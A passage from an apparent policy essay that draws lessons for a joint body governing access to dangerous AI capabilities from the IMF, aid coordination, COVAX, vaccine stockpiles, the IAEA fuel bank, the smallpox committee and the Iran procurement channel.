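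Temporary seats on the UN Security Council are useful for a similar reason. Most members hold a seat for only two years, so researchers can compare the same country with and without one. A country gets more World Bank projects while it holds a seat. Its need for roads and clinics presumably hasn't changed, but its vote has become more valuable to the large powers. Borrowers with a temporary seat also go through fewer rounds of negotiation before they receive an IMF loan. These results are about getting loans and agreeing terms, so they are weaker evidence than Stone's about what happens after a breach. They suggest that favouritism in an access body could begin at admission.

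Influence can also come from inside the intermediary. *IMF Programs* (Barro and Lee, 2002) found that the size and frequency of a country's IMF loans rose with its share of the Fund's capital and professional staff, and with its closeness to the United States, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. Nationals on the staff may simply know how to help their country put together a good application, which would be harmless, though unfair to other countries. An access body that recruited most of its technical staff from two or three American developers, as it might have to at first, should expect the same effect.

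### Evidence that conditions sometimes hold

In *The International Monetary Fund*, Steinwand and Stone (2007) reviewed the quantitative research and found that better methods had shown much of the conventional wisdom about the IMF to be wrong. But they agreed with critics about the influence of major powers, finding substantial evidence of it at every stage, from joining a programme to enforcing its terms. This influence does not necessarily make joint bodies useless.

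But joint agencies should be compared with donors who act alone, and those donors are not impartial either. Hagen summarizes the research as showing that national aid depends more on the donor's own interests than on recipients' needs, while needs count for more in the decisions of international agencies. Svensson cites two studies which found that rich countries gave almost half of their aid without any regard to reducing poverty. A joint agency swayed by its largest member may still be more impartial than that member would be alone. This is encouraging for an access body, although an agency that gives weight to need could still be lenient after a breach.

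Powerful donors do give a good deal of their aid through intermediaries. In 2001 the United States gave 27.5% of its aid through international institutions and France gave 38.2%, although this left them much less freedom to pursue their own aims. Hagen found this puzzling, because on Svensson's original theory neither country should have wanted an agent that cared more about poverty than it did. Whatever the reason, large states sometimes accept less control in return for something else. Both countries still kept most of their aid out of these institutions, so they could help a favourite directly.

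Programmes also failed more often than they would have if lenders always forgave broken conditions. About a third of the World Bank's adjustment programmes between 1980 and 1995 were never completed, and the IMF's completion rate from 1992 to 1998 was 56%. Some programmes may have lapsed when a government lost interest, without anybody formally cancelling them. Still, a borrower could not assume that it would get all the money regardless of what it did.

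Another doubt is whether recipients would respond to a more credible threat. Svensson reports that whether a government reforms depends largely on its own institutions and politics. If so, donors cannot buy reform from a government that does not want it, and a more credible threat would mainly save them money. But threats may have looked ineffective only because nobody believed them, and the data cannot easily separate the two explanations. This doubt is smaller for AI access, because a company can usually restrict who logs in to a model much more easily than a government can close a loss-making state airline.

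Publicity sometimes works where threats do not. In Uganda, a survey of 250 primary schools found that only 13% of a government grant for their running costs reached them between 1991 and 1995. Much of the grant money came from donors. The World Bank had been monitoring the programme through the central ministries' accounts and thought it was going well. After the survey, the government began advertising in newspapers how much money it was sending to local officials and when. By 2001 schools were getting an average of 80% of the money they were due, and Svensson attributes a significant part of the improvement to the advertisements. Parents and head teachers could see what they were owed and complain, and nobody had to cut off the grant.

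An access body could copy this fairly easily by giving the power company the right to see which of its addresses a security firm had tested. The company would notice any unauthorised ones at once. It has a much stronger interest in catching them than any member of the body does, and it has no reason to care whether the firm is an important customer of OpenAI.

### Where access to AI differs from aid

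Aid donors hesitate to punish broken conditions because the recipients are poor, whereas developers hesitate mostly because they would lose revenue. *Company influence on foreign aid disbursment* (Villanger 2003) examines whether aid conditions are still credible when companies also influence whether a donor pays. This case is closer to AI than the classic aid dilemma because it adds commercial pressure to concern for the poor.

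The developer's problem is in one way easier to solve than the donor's, because the developer needs only an agent that does not share its revenue. Any organisation that charges the same fee whether or not a customer stays would do. However kind it is, it would have no financial reason to forgive a breach. A donor has to find an agent that cares less about the poor than the donor does, which is uncomfortable and, as Hagen showed, may be the wrong choice.

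Some of the old dilemma remains, because a suspended firm's customers may include hospitals and power companies. A soft-hearted agent would hesitate to suspend a firm with such customers, and a careless firm might seek them out as protection. The best answer is probably to arrange in advance for another approved firm to take over the work, so that the agent can punish the first firm without harming its customers. Donors have tried to do this by paying charities instead of governments, but a government is much harder to replace than a contractor.

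The pressures that weakened the IMF's enforcement came from governments and had nothing to do with revenue. Nor would a contract with the developer restrain a government that can act by letter, as Washington did in June. If a member of the body is also the government with legal power over the servers, Stone's results suggest that the body would hold most users to its published rules but restore a few users' access within days of suspending them. If the body published the length of each suspension and the breach that led to it, outsiders could at least repeat Stone's comparison for its users.

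A mistake can also be harder to correct when granting access to AI than when giving aid. If the World Bank pays an instalment to a government that has broken its promises, it has wasted some money, but it can refuse to pay the next one. All the models of conditional aid rely on the threat of withholding that next instalment. A similar threat would not deter someone who wants an AI model for a single attack, because they would not need access again.

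The body would then have to rely more on choosing users well, especially where unsafe use could do great harm. Suppose that safe use is worth 7 to the firm and 4 to the developer, as before, and that unsafe use is worth the same to them but does the public an average of 20 in harm. Giving access is worthwhile on balance if the body thinks the applicant is at least 45% likely to be careful. If the average harm is 200, as it might be for a capability that could help to start an epidemic, the body would have to be at least 94.5% sure. An access body can admit people fairly freely when the harm is 20 and correct its mistakes through suspensions, provided they last. When the harm is 200, it has to get nearly every admission right, and a reputation for punishing breaches firmly but fairly will not make up for a bad choice.

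## What has gone wrong in bodies that coordinate aid

The World Bank and the IMF have their own money and staff. A new access body would have little of either, and its members could still deal with users on their own. It would therefore be more like the groups that independent donors set up to coordinate their aid. Several of those groups have disappointed, and some of the reasons would also apply to AI access, while others are specific to aid.

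### Too many donors

In 1995 the average aid-receiving country dealt with 9 donor governments from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. By 2013 it dealt with 19, or 30 donors if international agencies are included.

Each donor needs capable local people to run its projects, and poor countries have few of them. Knack and Rahman (2007), in *Donor fragmentation and bureaucratic quality in aid recipients*, modelled how many of a government's administrators a donor hires for its own projects. A donor with one project in fifty gains by hiring the ministry's best accountant, because most of the harm falls on the other forty-nine. A donor that runs most of the projects would mainly harm its own, so it hires fewer administrators. A donor also hires fewer if it cares whether other donors' projects succeed.

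Knack and Rahman compared the model with an index of bureaucratic quality for 1982 to 2001. Quality tended to decline where aid was split among many small donors and where international agencies provided a smaller share of it. This does not prove that fragmentation caused the declines, because donors may also set up separate projects where a ministry is already failing. In *Aid fragmentation and aid effectiveness*, Dreher, Gehring and Michaelowa report that fragmentation has few harmful effects on growth, school enrolment or bureaucratic quality, except where the recipient lacks administrative capacity.

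That exception matters for AI access because a small water company may have one security engineer, while a large bank can fill in five developers' forms. Suppose each application takes 40 hours and each developer then requires reports that take 5 hours a month. Applying and reporting to five developers would take the engineer 500 hours in the first year, about a quarter of a working year. One application and one set of reports would take 100 hours.

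Developers could make most of this saving by agreeing on a common form and a common report, while still making their own decisions. The form would have to satisfy the most demanding developer, so it would be longer than most current forms, and a firm that wanted only one developer's model would be slightly worse off.

### One target out of thirteen

Donors have long known about this problem. In the Paris Declaration of 2005, donors and recipients promised to stop duplicating each other's work and set 13 measurable targets for 2010. The OECD's *Aid Effectiveness 2005-10* (2011) reported that they had met only one. Koenders and Abdel-Malek wrote in *Are We Ready to Meet Today's Development Challenges?* (2011) that they had met even that one only by the narrowest of margins. The two chaired the international working party on making aid more effective, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate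 the failure.

The OECD also found considerable progress towards many of the other 12 targets, so the outcome was a little better than the count suggests. *Aid Effectiveness 2011* adds that recipient governments seem to have done more to keep their promises than donors did.

The target donors met was to coordinate their support for recipients' own capacity. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, summed it up as a commitment by donors to talk more to each other. Talking is easy for donors because they can still run their projects as before.

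Mali, which the OECD's aid committee chose as a pilot country in 1996, is one example. *The Hard Challenge of Aid Coordination* (Bourguignon and Platteau, 2015) describes a joint technical office there that saved everybody time by giving the government one contact instead of many. Donors also shared information fairly well in health and education, but they would not pool their money. In 2009 only 15% of rural development work came under joint programmes, against a goal of 66% for 2010. Donors had 65 separate units for running rural projects in 2006 and still had 60 in 2008. At that rate, closing the rest would take another 24 years.

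An access body could easily end up the same way, as a committee on top of five developer programmes that all keep running, leaving applicants with six processes instead of five. To prevent this, the founding agreement could set a date on which each developer closes its own process for the capabilities the body covers. The developers would then have no fallback if the joint process failed, so it would be sensible to start with one narrow capability, such as building exploits for industrial control systems.

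### Why donors hold on to control

Donors mostly agree that coordination saves money and makes it harder for a recipient to play them off against each other. They are still reluctant to coordinate, which Bourguignon and Platteau attribute to the political drawbacks. A donor that follows a common policy can no longer use its own aid to influence a recipient government, and its voters may feel that it has given up some independence.

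In the model, the benefit of joining depends on how many other donors have joined. If only one donor insists on honest accounts, the recipient can turn to a more lenient one, but it can't do this once enough donors insist.

Suppose six AI developers are considering joining an access body. Membership costs each of them 5 a year in lost business and staff time. Each member gains 2 for every other member, because one fewer rival can take the customers that member turns away. A developer that joins alone loses 5. It loses 1 if two others are members, but gains 1 if three are. It is therefore stable for nobody to join or for all six to join, and which happens depends on what the developers expect of each other.

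The developers could solve this version of the problem fairly simply by signing an agreement that takes effect only once four of them have signed, so that none would risk being the only member. The fourth signature might take a long time, and the developer asked for it could demand special terms.

The payoffs change if an outsider profits from the members' strictness. Suppose a developer that stays out picks up rejected customers worth 2 for every member. It then gets 2 for each other member whether or not it joins, but loses the 5 only if it joins, so it does better by staying out however many others join. If all six developers reason this way, none joins and each gets nothing, although each would have made 5 if all had joined.

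Bourguignon and Platteau suspect that newer donors such as China are in this second position, because a country that dislikes Western lectures on governance can borrow from them instead. AI developers are probably in the same position, so promises among themselves would not be enough. Governments would have to make developers lose more than 5 by staying out, for example by buying AI services only from members, which would leave governments with fewer suppliers to choose from.

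In the model, large donors prefer less coordination than small ones because they value their independence more. If the large donors can set the level of coordination, they choose a lower one than an authority that weighed everyone's interests would, and less aid reaches the poor. Adding members also leads each existing member to do less, because it can rely on the others' efforts.

The United States and the largest developers would have the same position in an access body that big donors have in aid coordination. Weak obligations might persuade them to join, but everyone else would then have weak obligations too. A body of smaller developers and middle-sized countries could agree on stricter rules but would control few of the models with dangerous capabilities.

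Some of this resistance is particular to governments. Voters may object on principle to foreigners deciding how to spend their taxes. Companies often give up control by contract if the terms are good enough, so OpenAI might be easier to persuade with money than a foreign ministry would be.

### The Haiti commission

An earthquake killed an estimated 230,000 people in Haiti in January 2010. That April the Haitian government created the Interim Haiti Recovery Commission, which had 18 months to plan, coordinate and oversee the reconstruction. Prime Minister Jean-Max Bellerive and former US president Bill Clinton chaired its board. Haitians had to fill at least half the seats, and a donor could have a representative if it pledged at least $100 million over two years or $200 million in debt relief.

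The commission filled its staff posts much more slowly than its board seats. *Haiti Reconstruction* (2011), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the commission had filled 53 of about 100 posts by December 2010. In January 2011 it had filled only 12 of the 34 posts it considered most urgent. It used a different method for each of its first three rounds of project reviews. It also relied on experts from donors and Haitian ministries to judge the proposals, although donors were submitting projects themselves.

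The commission nevertheless approved 29 projects worth $1.7 billion in August 2010, more than half of the $3.2 billion it had approved by the following March. It had decided to review projects first and hire staff later, to avoid delaying the reconstruction. That was understandable when about two million people had lost their homes, but it left few staff to check the projects afterwards.

The office meant to monitor projects and investigate corruption was affected most. Some board members thought it would duplicate the donors' own checks, and the board did not agree to create it until October 2010. Its director started work with no other staff in late March 2011, when the commission had about seven months left.

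The commission also had no money to direct. Donors submitted projects for approval and paid for them separately, and the commission could approve projects without secure funding. The Haitian government had estimated that debris removal and agriculture needed nearly the same amount, but the commission approved about seven times as much for agriculture as for debris removal. GAO attributed such mismatches partly to unclear Haitian priorities, so the power to move money would not have fully fixed them. A separate fund supported projects that donors might not otherwise pay for. Donors intended to give it about 11% of what they had pledged for the first two years, and they kept no explicit control over money in the fund. That 11% gives a rough idea of how much control they were willing to give up, even after a disaster on this scale.

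The earthquake had killed an estimated 17% of civil servants and destroyed almost every ministry building, and few organisations would have started well in these conditions. US officials thought that regular board meetings had improved coordination, and cited an agreement between France and the United States to rebuild the general hospital in Port-au-Prince.

Even without a disaster around it, an access body could make the same mistake of accepting a task before it had the staff to do it. It could start by hearing appeals, which takes only a few panellists, while developers kept deciding whom to admit. It could then take over admissions once it had trained reviewers. Open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed models, so if the body took a year to hire its staff, the models it was set up to control would probably have open-weight equivalents before it started work.

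Staff also cost money. The Haiti commission expected to spend nearly $15 million over its 18 months, or about $10 million a year. If an access body cost the same each year and divided the bill equally among 1,000 applicants, each would pay $10,000. A bank could easily pay that, but a rural water company might not apply. Borrowing reviewers from developers would be cheaper, but it would create a conflict of interest. The body could reduce that conflict by never letting reviewers judge applications for their own employer's models, but they would then know less about the models they were judging.

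Some of the commission's burdens came from Haiti's sovereignty. The commission was helping to govern someone else's country, so it had to give Haitians half the seats on its board, train local staff and prepare to hand its work to a permanent Haitian agency. A security firm that applies for access to an AI model has no similar claim to run the body that judges its application.

### Suspending aid together

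Donors in Mali met to decide whether the government had reached agreed targets, but each then decided for itself whether to pay. The European Union's delegation was the only donor to withhold budget support, money paid straight into the government's budget, for two years in a row. Bourguignon and Platteau report that some other donors thought the EU too harsh, while others disagreed with the indicators or with how the EU had read them. Budget support made up only 12% of EU aid to Mali, so the government lost a small part of one donor's money.

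Mozambique's donors did act together after it emerged that the previous government had guaranteed loans in 2013 and 2014 without telling the IMF, the donors or the public. The IMF stopped its lending, and a group of donors known as the G14 suspended its payments. The group had once had 19 members but was down to 14 by 2016. It had pledged $467 million for that year, which was 12% of all public spending, according to the news site Club of Mozambique. The site also reports that the group's letter called the debts "a violation of the Basic Principles of Partnership".

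A single donor could not have had the same effect. In an earlier phase of the programme, Germany paid €47 million out of roughly €1.15 billion, according to the German development bank KfW's *Ex post evaluation* (2016). If Germany alone had stopped paying, Mozambique would have lost about 4% of the support.

The two groups probably behaved differently because the breaches were so different. Donors in Mali could argue about whether an indicator was good enough, but nobody could dispute that the loans in Mozambique existed, and parliament had not approved them. An access body would therefore find it easier to keep its members united if its rules referred to events, such as testing a network without its owner's consent, rather than to security scores. Such rules would miss a firm that gradually became careless without doing anything obviously wrong.

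Even a united group can punish only what it knows about. Mozambique's donors learned of the loans two to three years after the government had guaranteed them, despite formal scrutiny of their aid. The Commission, Mozambique's planning ministry and the evaluation departments of seven donor countries managed the European Commission's *Independent Evaluation of Budget Support in Mozambique* (2014), but a study of how a government spends its budget won't necessarily reveal a loan kept out of that budget. Hanlon's *Following donor-designed path to Mozambique's $2.2 billion secret debt deal* puts the total at $2.2 billion, nearly five years of support at the 2016 rate. Mozambique would have to repay the loans, so they were not a pure gain, but officials who expected to keep them secret had little reason to worry about losing aid.

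#### No way back

The donors also had trouble ending the suspension. They told the government that it first had to discuss measures to restore trust with "national institutions", according to Club of Mozambique. It is hard to tell when a government has met such a condition. The G14 later accepted an auditor's summary of what had happened to the money, but complained of "major gaps" in it and asked for the full report. The finance ministry told investors that the freeze had "no clear timeline" for ending and had seriously hurt its accounts. The ministry estimated that the lost grants were worth 10% of state revenue, according to Club of Mozambique.

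The finance minister, Adriano Maleiane, announced a hiring freeze and limits on official travel, but promised to protect health and education. Officials in the previous government had arranged the loans, so other people bore much of the punishment. Hanlon writes that one could also see the donors' response as unfair because, on his account, the deal followed a path that donors had designed. Swiss and Russian banks arranged the secret loans, and sellers in France, Germany and Israel supplied the goods, all at a large profit.

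An access body should therefore publish what a suspended user has to do to return. After an unauthorised test, for example, a security firm might have to hand over its records of every test in the past six months, warn the owner of the network and put a named manager in charge of permissions. Once the firm had done this, the body would have to restore its access within five days. Some firms would meet the conditions and remain careless, so the body would need staff to watch returning firms more closely for a while.

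Investigators should have an easier time with a security firm than Mozambique's donors had with a government, because a contract can require a firm to show its records before it gets access, while a sovereign state can refuse. National cyber agencies would probably claim the same secrecy as other parts of a government. The body would have to accept weaker checks on them or refuse to serve them, and if it accepted weaker checks, private applicants would certainly ask why.

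The suspension of aid to Mozambique affected less than the full 12% of spending because some donors had already begun paying their share for 2016 when the group agreed to stop. AI developers would not have this problem, because they do not provide access to hosted models in annual instalments and could all cut off the same user on the same day.

### Keeping quiet about breaches

When only the defrauded agency punishes a corrupt official, he can move on to another donor and start again. Bourguignon and Platteau consider whether donors could prevent this by warning each other, so that a single fraud would ruin his reputation with all of them. Such warnings would work like a shared register of suspensions among AI developers.

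They find that donors have little reason to contribute to such a register. Investigating and reporting a fraud takes time and doesn't benefit the agency that has already lost its money. It can also embarrass the agency, since taxpayers and charitable givers may conclude that an agency that reports fraud is careless and move their support to one that has kept quiet. Careless agencies that pay out quickly can then drive out the careful ones, or push them into relaxing their rules.

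Developers would have the same worry. If OpenAI reported 40 breaches in a year and a competitor reported 2, journalists would probably write about OpenAI's poor vetting, even if the competitor had hardly looked for breaches. An access body could treat breaches that a developer finds and reports as evidence that the developer's monitoring works, much as Bourguignon and Platteau suggest for rating aid agencies. It would have to audit a random sample of accounts at each company to identify the developers that weren't looking. Suppose auditors examined 500 accounts at each developer and found 5 breaches at both, of which OpenAI had already reported 4 and the competitor none. The public would have a much better idea of which company to trust.

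The audits would be expensive, and customers would object to outsiders reading their logs. Another way to encourage reporting, in theory, is to make the offender repay the agency it cheated before anyone takes its name off the blacklist. This would work poorly for AI, because the victim of a cyberattack is seldom the developer, and a company cannot return an exploit the way a ministry can return money. The body could at least reimburse developers for their investigations, without letting them profit from an accusation.

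### Members that bought outside the scheme

During the Covid-19 pandemic, many governments joined COVAX, a scheme for buying vaccines together. Pooling their orders would spread the risk that any one vaccine failed and let the scheme send doses where people needed them most. COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses in 2021, and 1.8 billion to 92 poorer economies by early 2022. Shortly before a funding summit on 2 June 2021, the *COVAX Joint Statement* from CEPI, the coalition that funded vaccine development for the scheme, still described those goals as well within reach.

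Gavi, the vaccine alliance that ran purchasing for COVAX, had deals for 2.155 billion doses by 6 June, according to its *Report to the Board* (2021). But Health Policy Watch's *COVAX May Only Deliver 20% Of Vaccine Target By June* reported that the Serum Institute of India, a major supplier, had stopped its deliveries. In a later board paper, Gavi expected COVAX to pass 2 billion doses only by the end of March 2022. COVAX also had an independent group to check how it divided doses among countries, but even a perfectly fair division could not make up for the shortage.

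India had halted vaccine exports in March 2021, and rich countries were keeping the supplies they had bought. Devex, a development news outlet, reported that high-income and upper-middle-income countries had administered 80% of the 5.5 billion doses used up to that point. Health Policy Watch concluded that governments' separate deals with manufacturers had undermined the scheme. Donations were also slow to fill the gap, and by 27 August 2021 rich countries had shipped only about 10% of the nearly 900 million doses they had promised, according to Devex.

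COVAX did get its first deliveries to Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire within 80 days of the first vaccinations in rich countries, which Gavi presented as a gain for fairness. COVAX should be compared with what poorer countries would have received on their own, which for many might have been very little in early 2021.

An access body could repeat the Indian problem if it relied on models from a single country, because that country's government could stop the supply, as Washington did in June 2026. Contracts with developers in two or three countries would give some protection, but the strongest models are American, so a backup supplier's model would probably be weaker. Applicants would also have to connect their systems to two models and test both. The body should count the defenders who are actually using a model, since an agreement can come long before any access, as ENISA found with Mythos.

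In AI, a separate deal would undermine the joint body's conditions, because the user who made it could ignore them. It would take little from the body's other users, since places on a hosted model are rarely scarce. Vaccines were scarce early in the pandemic, so each dose a rich country bought left COVAX with one fewer to buy.

Members who have already secured their own supply also lose interest in the joint scheme. Under Trump's voluntary review, American agencies can already see some new models before other trusted partners do, so it would barely affect them if an access body took months to reach a decision. The founding agreement could require members to get hazardous capabilities for their own defenders through the body, on the same terms as everyone else. The US government would almost certainly refuse to include its intelligence agencies. Exempting them might be an acceptable concession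 if civilian departments and national laboratories still had to apply, because the government would then have some reason to want quick and sensible decisions.

### A joint body that decides in two days

Some joint bodies work fast. The International Coordinating Group on Vaccine Provision has released vaccines from emergency stockpiles since 1997, when four organisations founded it after large outbreaks of meningitis in Africa. They are the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies, Médecins Sans Frontières, UNICEF and the World Health Organization, or WHO, which sets out the timetable:

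| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The country sends its request | 7 days after it confirms the outbreak |
| WHO checks the request and passes it to the members | 1 day |
| The four members decide by consensus | 2 working days, once they have all the information |
| UNICEF delivers the vaccine | 7 days |
| The country starts vaccinating | 10 days after delivery |

The times for the country's own steps are recommendations, and all the figures are goals rather than measured results. If everyone met these goals, a country would start vaccinating about 27 days after confirming an outbreak. The vote takes two of those days, so a faster vote would save little time.

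By October 2022 the group had shipped about 236 million doses against meningitis, yellow fever and cholera. Any country can apply, and it knows in advance what it needs: evidence of an outbreak, laboratory confirmation of the disease, enough cold storage, a plan for mass vaccination and proof that it can carry out the plan. The vaccine is already stored at the manufacturers' sites, so the members don't have to find a supplier or raise money during an epidemic.

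Gavi pays for the stockpiles but is not one of the four members. Countries that qualify for Gavi's support get the vaccine free, and others repay the cost. Gavi gained the right to attend as an observer around October 2017, according to the minutes of its *Programme and Policy Committee Meeting* (2017). An access body could similarly let a funder observe its decisions without voting on them. Some funders would give less on those terms, so the body might need more funders.

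The body could also copy the checklist and the deadline. It would need reviewers on call and an agreement with developers to keep enough computing power free for approved users. It should publish the total time from the first application as well as the time its members take to vote. The vaccine group's two-day deadline starts only when it has all the necessary information, so a slow access body with the same rule could meet the deadline by asking for one more document.

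The group worked quickly, but an external evaluation covering 2006 to 2017 still aimed to make its decisions more transparent and improve its communication, according to WHO's *International Coordinating Group on Vaccine Provision (2017)* (2025). *Reform of the International Coordinating Group for Vaccine Provision* (2019) then set out a new accountability framework. At that time, the group made its decisions in three separate committees, one each for meningitis, yellow fever and cholera. An access body might also want separate committees for cyber and biology, because few people are expert in both, but it would then have to pay for two sets of reviewers.

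Its consensus rule would be harder to copy. The four members are humanitarian and health organisations that want roughly the same thing, and they do not compete for customers. If they release vaccine to the wrong place, they waste doses that another country may need, but they do not arm anybody. Under the same rule, an access body that included rival developers would give each of them a veto, and its mistakes could be much more dangerous.

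The vaccine group also never has to take anything back, because a country uses its doses and sends a new request if there is another outbreak. An access body could do the same for some work by approving single jobs, such as a 30-day test of one power company's network. Most permissions would then expire, so the body would need to suspend far fewer users. A firm with twenty clients would have to apply twenty times a year, so the body would have to keep the firm's papers on file and check only what was new, mainly whether the client had agreed to the test.

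## What happened when joint bodies controlled dangerous technology

Other joint bodies have controlled access to nuclear fuel, live smallpox virus and equipment that could help build a bomb. A wrong decision about these could do much more damage than a misdirected shipment of vaccine. The nuclear fuel bank in Kazakhstan and the World Health Organization's smallpox committee still exist. A channel for selling sensitive equipment to Iran ended in a legal dispute in 2025, and an organisation building reactors in North Korea abandoned them in 2006.

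### Fuel for a country that nobody will sell to

Most nuclear reactors run on low-enriched uranium. A country that fears its supplier might cut it off has a reason to build its own enrichment plant, which could also make material for a bomb. To remove that reason, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, keeps a fuel bank in eastern Kazakhstan. The IAEA owns the uranium there and can sell it to a member state that can't buy fuel anywhere else.

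The IAEA's 35-state Board of Governors authorised the uranium fuel bank in December 2010. Donors including the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the United States and the European Union gave about $150 million. In 2011 Kazakhstan offered to host the bank, which was planned to hold up to 90 tonnes of uranium, enough to fuel one large reactor, according to Arms Control Today. The last 28 cylinders arrived in 2019, nine years after the Board's decision. The IAEA says the uranium in them came from Kazakhstan and that a Russian plant enriched it.

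The Board settled the conditions of release before any country had applied. Under the IAEA rules, a country can buy from the bank if it meets all five:

- exceptional circumstances have disrupted the fuel supply to one of its nuclear power plants
- it cannot get fuel on the market, from another state or in any other way
- the IAEA's latest report on it found that it had not diverted any declared nuclear material
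- the Board is not considering any problem with inspections there
- it has a full inspection agreement with the IAEA, which will cover the new fuel

The Director General checks the request against this list and keeps the Board informed, but the Board does not vote on the buyer. The country pays the full cost of replacing what it takes. It must also promise to use the uranium only as power-reactor fuel, and not to enrich it further or pass it on without the IAEA's agreement.

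No supplier can judge the buyer, because the suppliers handed over the uranium before anyone knew who would need it. The IAEA also doesn't consider whether the country's usual supplier had a good reason for cutting it off. A government could still interfere, most easily through the fourth condition. If some Board members put a complaint about the buyer's inspections on the agenda, the buyer would stop qualifying, even if the complaint later proved baseless. Kazakhstan is also landlocked, so a neighbour has to let the fuel through. According to the IAEA, the Board approved an agreement with Russia covering transport in both directions.

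These rules look sound but are almost untested. World Nuclear News' *Kazakhstan and IAEA agreement to strengthen nuclear cooperation* (2023) still reported a stock of 90 tonnes, so apparently no country had drawn on it by then. The bank has not yet had to sell fuel to a country that a powerful member wanted to punish, though its existence may have reassured some countries.

An access body could imitate the fuel bank by owning a copy of a strong model and offering it to users who had broken no rules but had lost access elsewhere. The European defenders who lost Mythos in June 2026 would have qualified. But models go out of date much faster than uranium. The uranium delivered to the bank in 2019 could still fuel a reactor, while GPT-2, which OpenAI released that year, would be useless to a security firm now. The fuel bank needed its suppliers' cooperation only until it was full, whereas an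 access body would have to acquire a new model every few months, and the developer or its government could refuse each time.

### Smallpox virus in two laboratories

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and VECTOR, a Russian state laboratory near Novosibirsk, hold the only authorised stocks of live variola virus, which causes smallpox. Since 1999 a WHO committee has overseen all research that uses the live virus. The committee also oversees safety inspections at both laboratories and the rules for sending the virus's DNA to other researchers, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

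A scientific subcommittee reviews proposals to use the live virus. The work must benefit public health, and WHO's member states must be able to get any vaccine, drug or test that results, according to the *Summary report of the 24th and 25th meetings* (2024). The full committee has met about once a year and reports annually to the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states vote. This schedule is much slower than a security firm would accept, but the committee has few proposals to consider. WHO reported that every proposal the subcommittee approved in 2013 and 2014 was to extend earlier work.

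Proposals that carry new kinds of risk need approval from a higher authority. In 2004 the committee voted to let researchers insert a fluorescent marker into the virus's genome to screen drugs faster, as Walgate reported in *Gene manipulation for variola?*. It also wanted to let laboratories around the world work with fragments of up to 20% of the genome. Miller's *7 recommendations on smallpox* explains that WHO still had to approve these ideas, some of which other researchers found controversial. Similarly, an AI access body could let staff renew a security firm's permission to test networks, but require its members to vote before anyone used a model on a new class of target.

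The research has been useful. A smallpox drug, NIOCH-14, received a licence in October 2022, according to slides published by the National Academies. The slides also list the two laboratories' planned work for 2020 to 2023, which included testing 15 promising compounds against the live virus.

The committee has lasted through long periods of hostility between Washington and Moscow. In 2024, two years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the World Health Assembly endorsed keeping the virus for research and planned its next review for 2029 or sooner. The arrangement suits both holders because each keeps its own stock and international inspectors visit the other's. The committee also hasn't had to make either government give up something it wanted, since it advised by consensus that the virus should be kept.

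Critics such as the People's Health Movement, a network of health activists, have repeatedly called for the two laboratories to destroy their stocks of the virus. The movement points out that by 2019 the committee itself saw no need to keep live virus for developing safer vaccines, beyond the studies it had already approved. Supporters of the research can answer that this doesn't settle whether live virus is needed for drugs and tests. WHO's member states have kept postponing destruction, and even if they agreed to it, WHO could not carry it out. If an inspection in Atlanta went badly, WHO could publish the result, but only American authorities could close the laboratory. In January 2025 the United States gave notice that it would leave WHO, so the committee now has even less influence over one of the two holders.

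OpenAI and Anthropic are in a similar position to the two laboratories because they also use the dangerous technology they hold. The smallpox committee's record suggests that a joint body could review a holder's own work for decades if the holder wants the reviews to continue. It provides little evidence about whether a joint body could make a holder serve others or stop serving them.

### Selling sensitive equipment to Iran

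The Iranian case is closer to AI access, because a joint body decided on individual requests to supply dual-use goods to a country that several of its members distrusted. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Its civilian factories still needed some equipment that could also help enrich uranium, so the parties set up a procurement channel to examine each proposed sale.

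The rules stand in the EEAS's *JCPOA Annex IV* (the EEAS is the EU's diplomatic service, and the JCPOA is the nuclear deal) and in the JCPOA Joint Commission's *Decision of the Joint Commission* (2016). A proposal went through these steps:

1. The exporting state sent it to the UN Security Council. It had to describe the item, name the seller and buyer, say where and how the buyer would use it, and include a certificate signed by an Iranian authority.
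2. An EU coordinator, who had no vote, passed it within one working day to a group made up of China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and Iran.
3. Each government had 20 working days to approve or reject it, and any of them could ask for 10 more.
4. If nobody had objected after 30 working days, the group recommended approval. One objection was enough to block it.
5. After an objection, two governments could ask the Joint Commission for a review, which took up to 10 more working days.
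6. The Security Council made the final decision.

Counting silence as approval was a good idea because no government could block a sale by failing to answer. An access body could use the same rule for fairly safe requests. For a tool that helps design pathogens, it would be reckless to give someone access because a member had not had time to read the file.

The review in step five was much weaker. The Joint Commission was made up of the same governments and also decided by consensus, so a review could succeed only if the objecting government changed its mind. A panel of outsiders would avoid this. The exporting state might never learn why it had lost, because a government that objected was encouraged, but not required, to explain itself.

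#### How the channel performed

By December 2024 the channel had processed 52 proposals from five states. It approved 37 and refused 5, and the exporting states withdrew the other 10. The average proposal took 50 calendar days, according to the UN Security Council's *Eighteenth six-month report of the Facilitator* (2024). That was a respectable pace for seven governments that included Iran and the United States, but it would be slow for decisions about software flaws, because open-weight models may be only four months behind the leading ones.

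The single-objection rule also did less damage than the earlier example might suggest. In that example, five members each wrongly rejected 10% of sound applicants, and a unanimity rule turned away 41% of them. If the governments other than Iran objected independently, each objected to only about 2% of the proposals. Even if all 10 withdrawals followed an objection, that rate would be about 6%. However, exporting states probably held back sales they expected to fail, so the channel's refusals may understate how many sales the rule prevented.

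Checks continued after delivery. Iran had to let the exporting state see how the buyer was using dual-use equipment, and let IAEA inspectors visit the places where it used items made specifically for nuclear work. The Joint Commission could send experts if the exporting state wanted help. These checks were practical because a pump or machine tool is in one place at a time, where an inspector can look at it.

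#### After the United States left

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018. The group continued without it, so the channel still formally existed. In the six months before the withdrawal, the group had reviewed 13 proposals from three states (UN Security Council, 2018). The next report to the Council listed five new proposals, all from one state.

Proposals later dwindled, with no new ones in the second half of 2022 (UN, 2022). Between December 2024 and May 2025, the group met five times with nothing to review, according to the UN Security Council's *Report of the Joint Commission to the Security Council* (2025). By then it had held 99 meetings, nearly two for every proposal it had processed.

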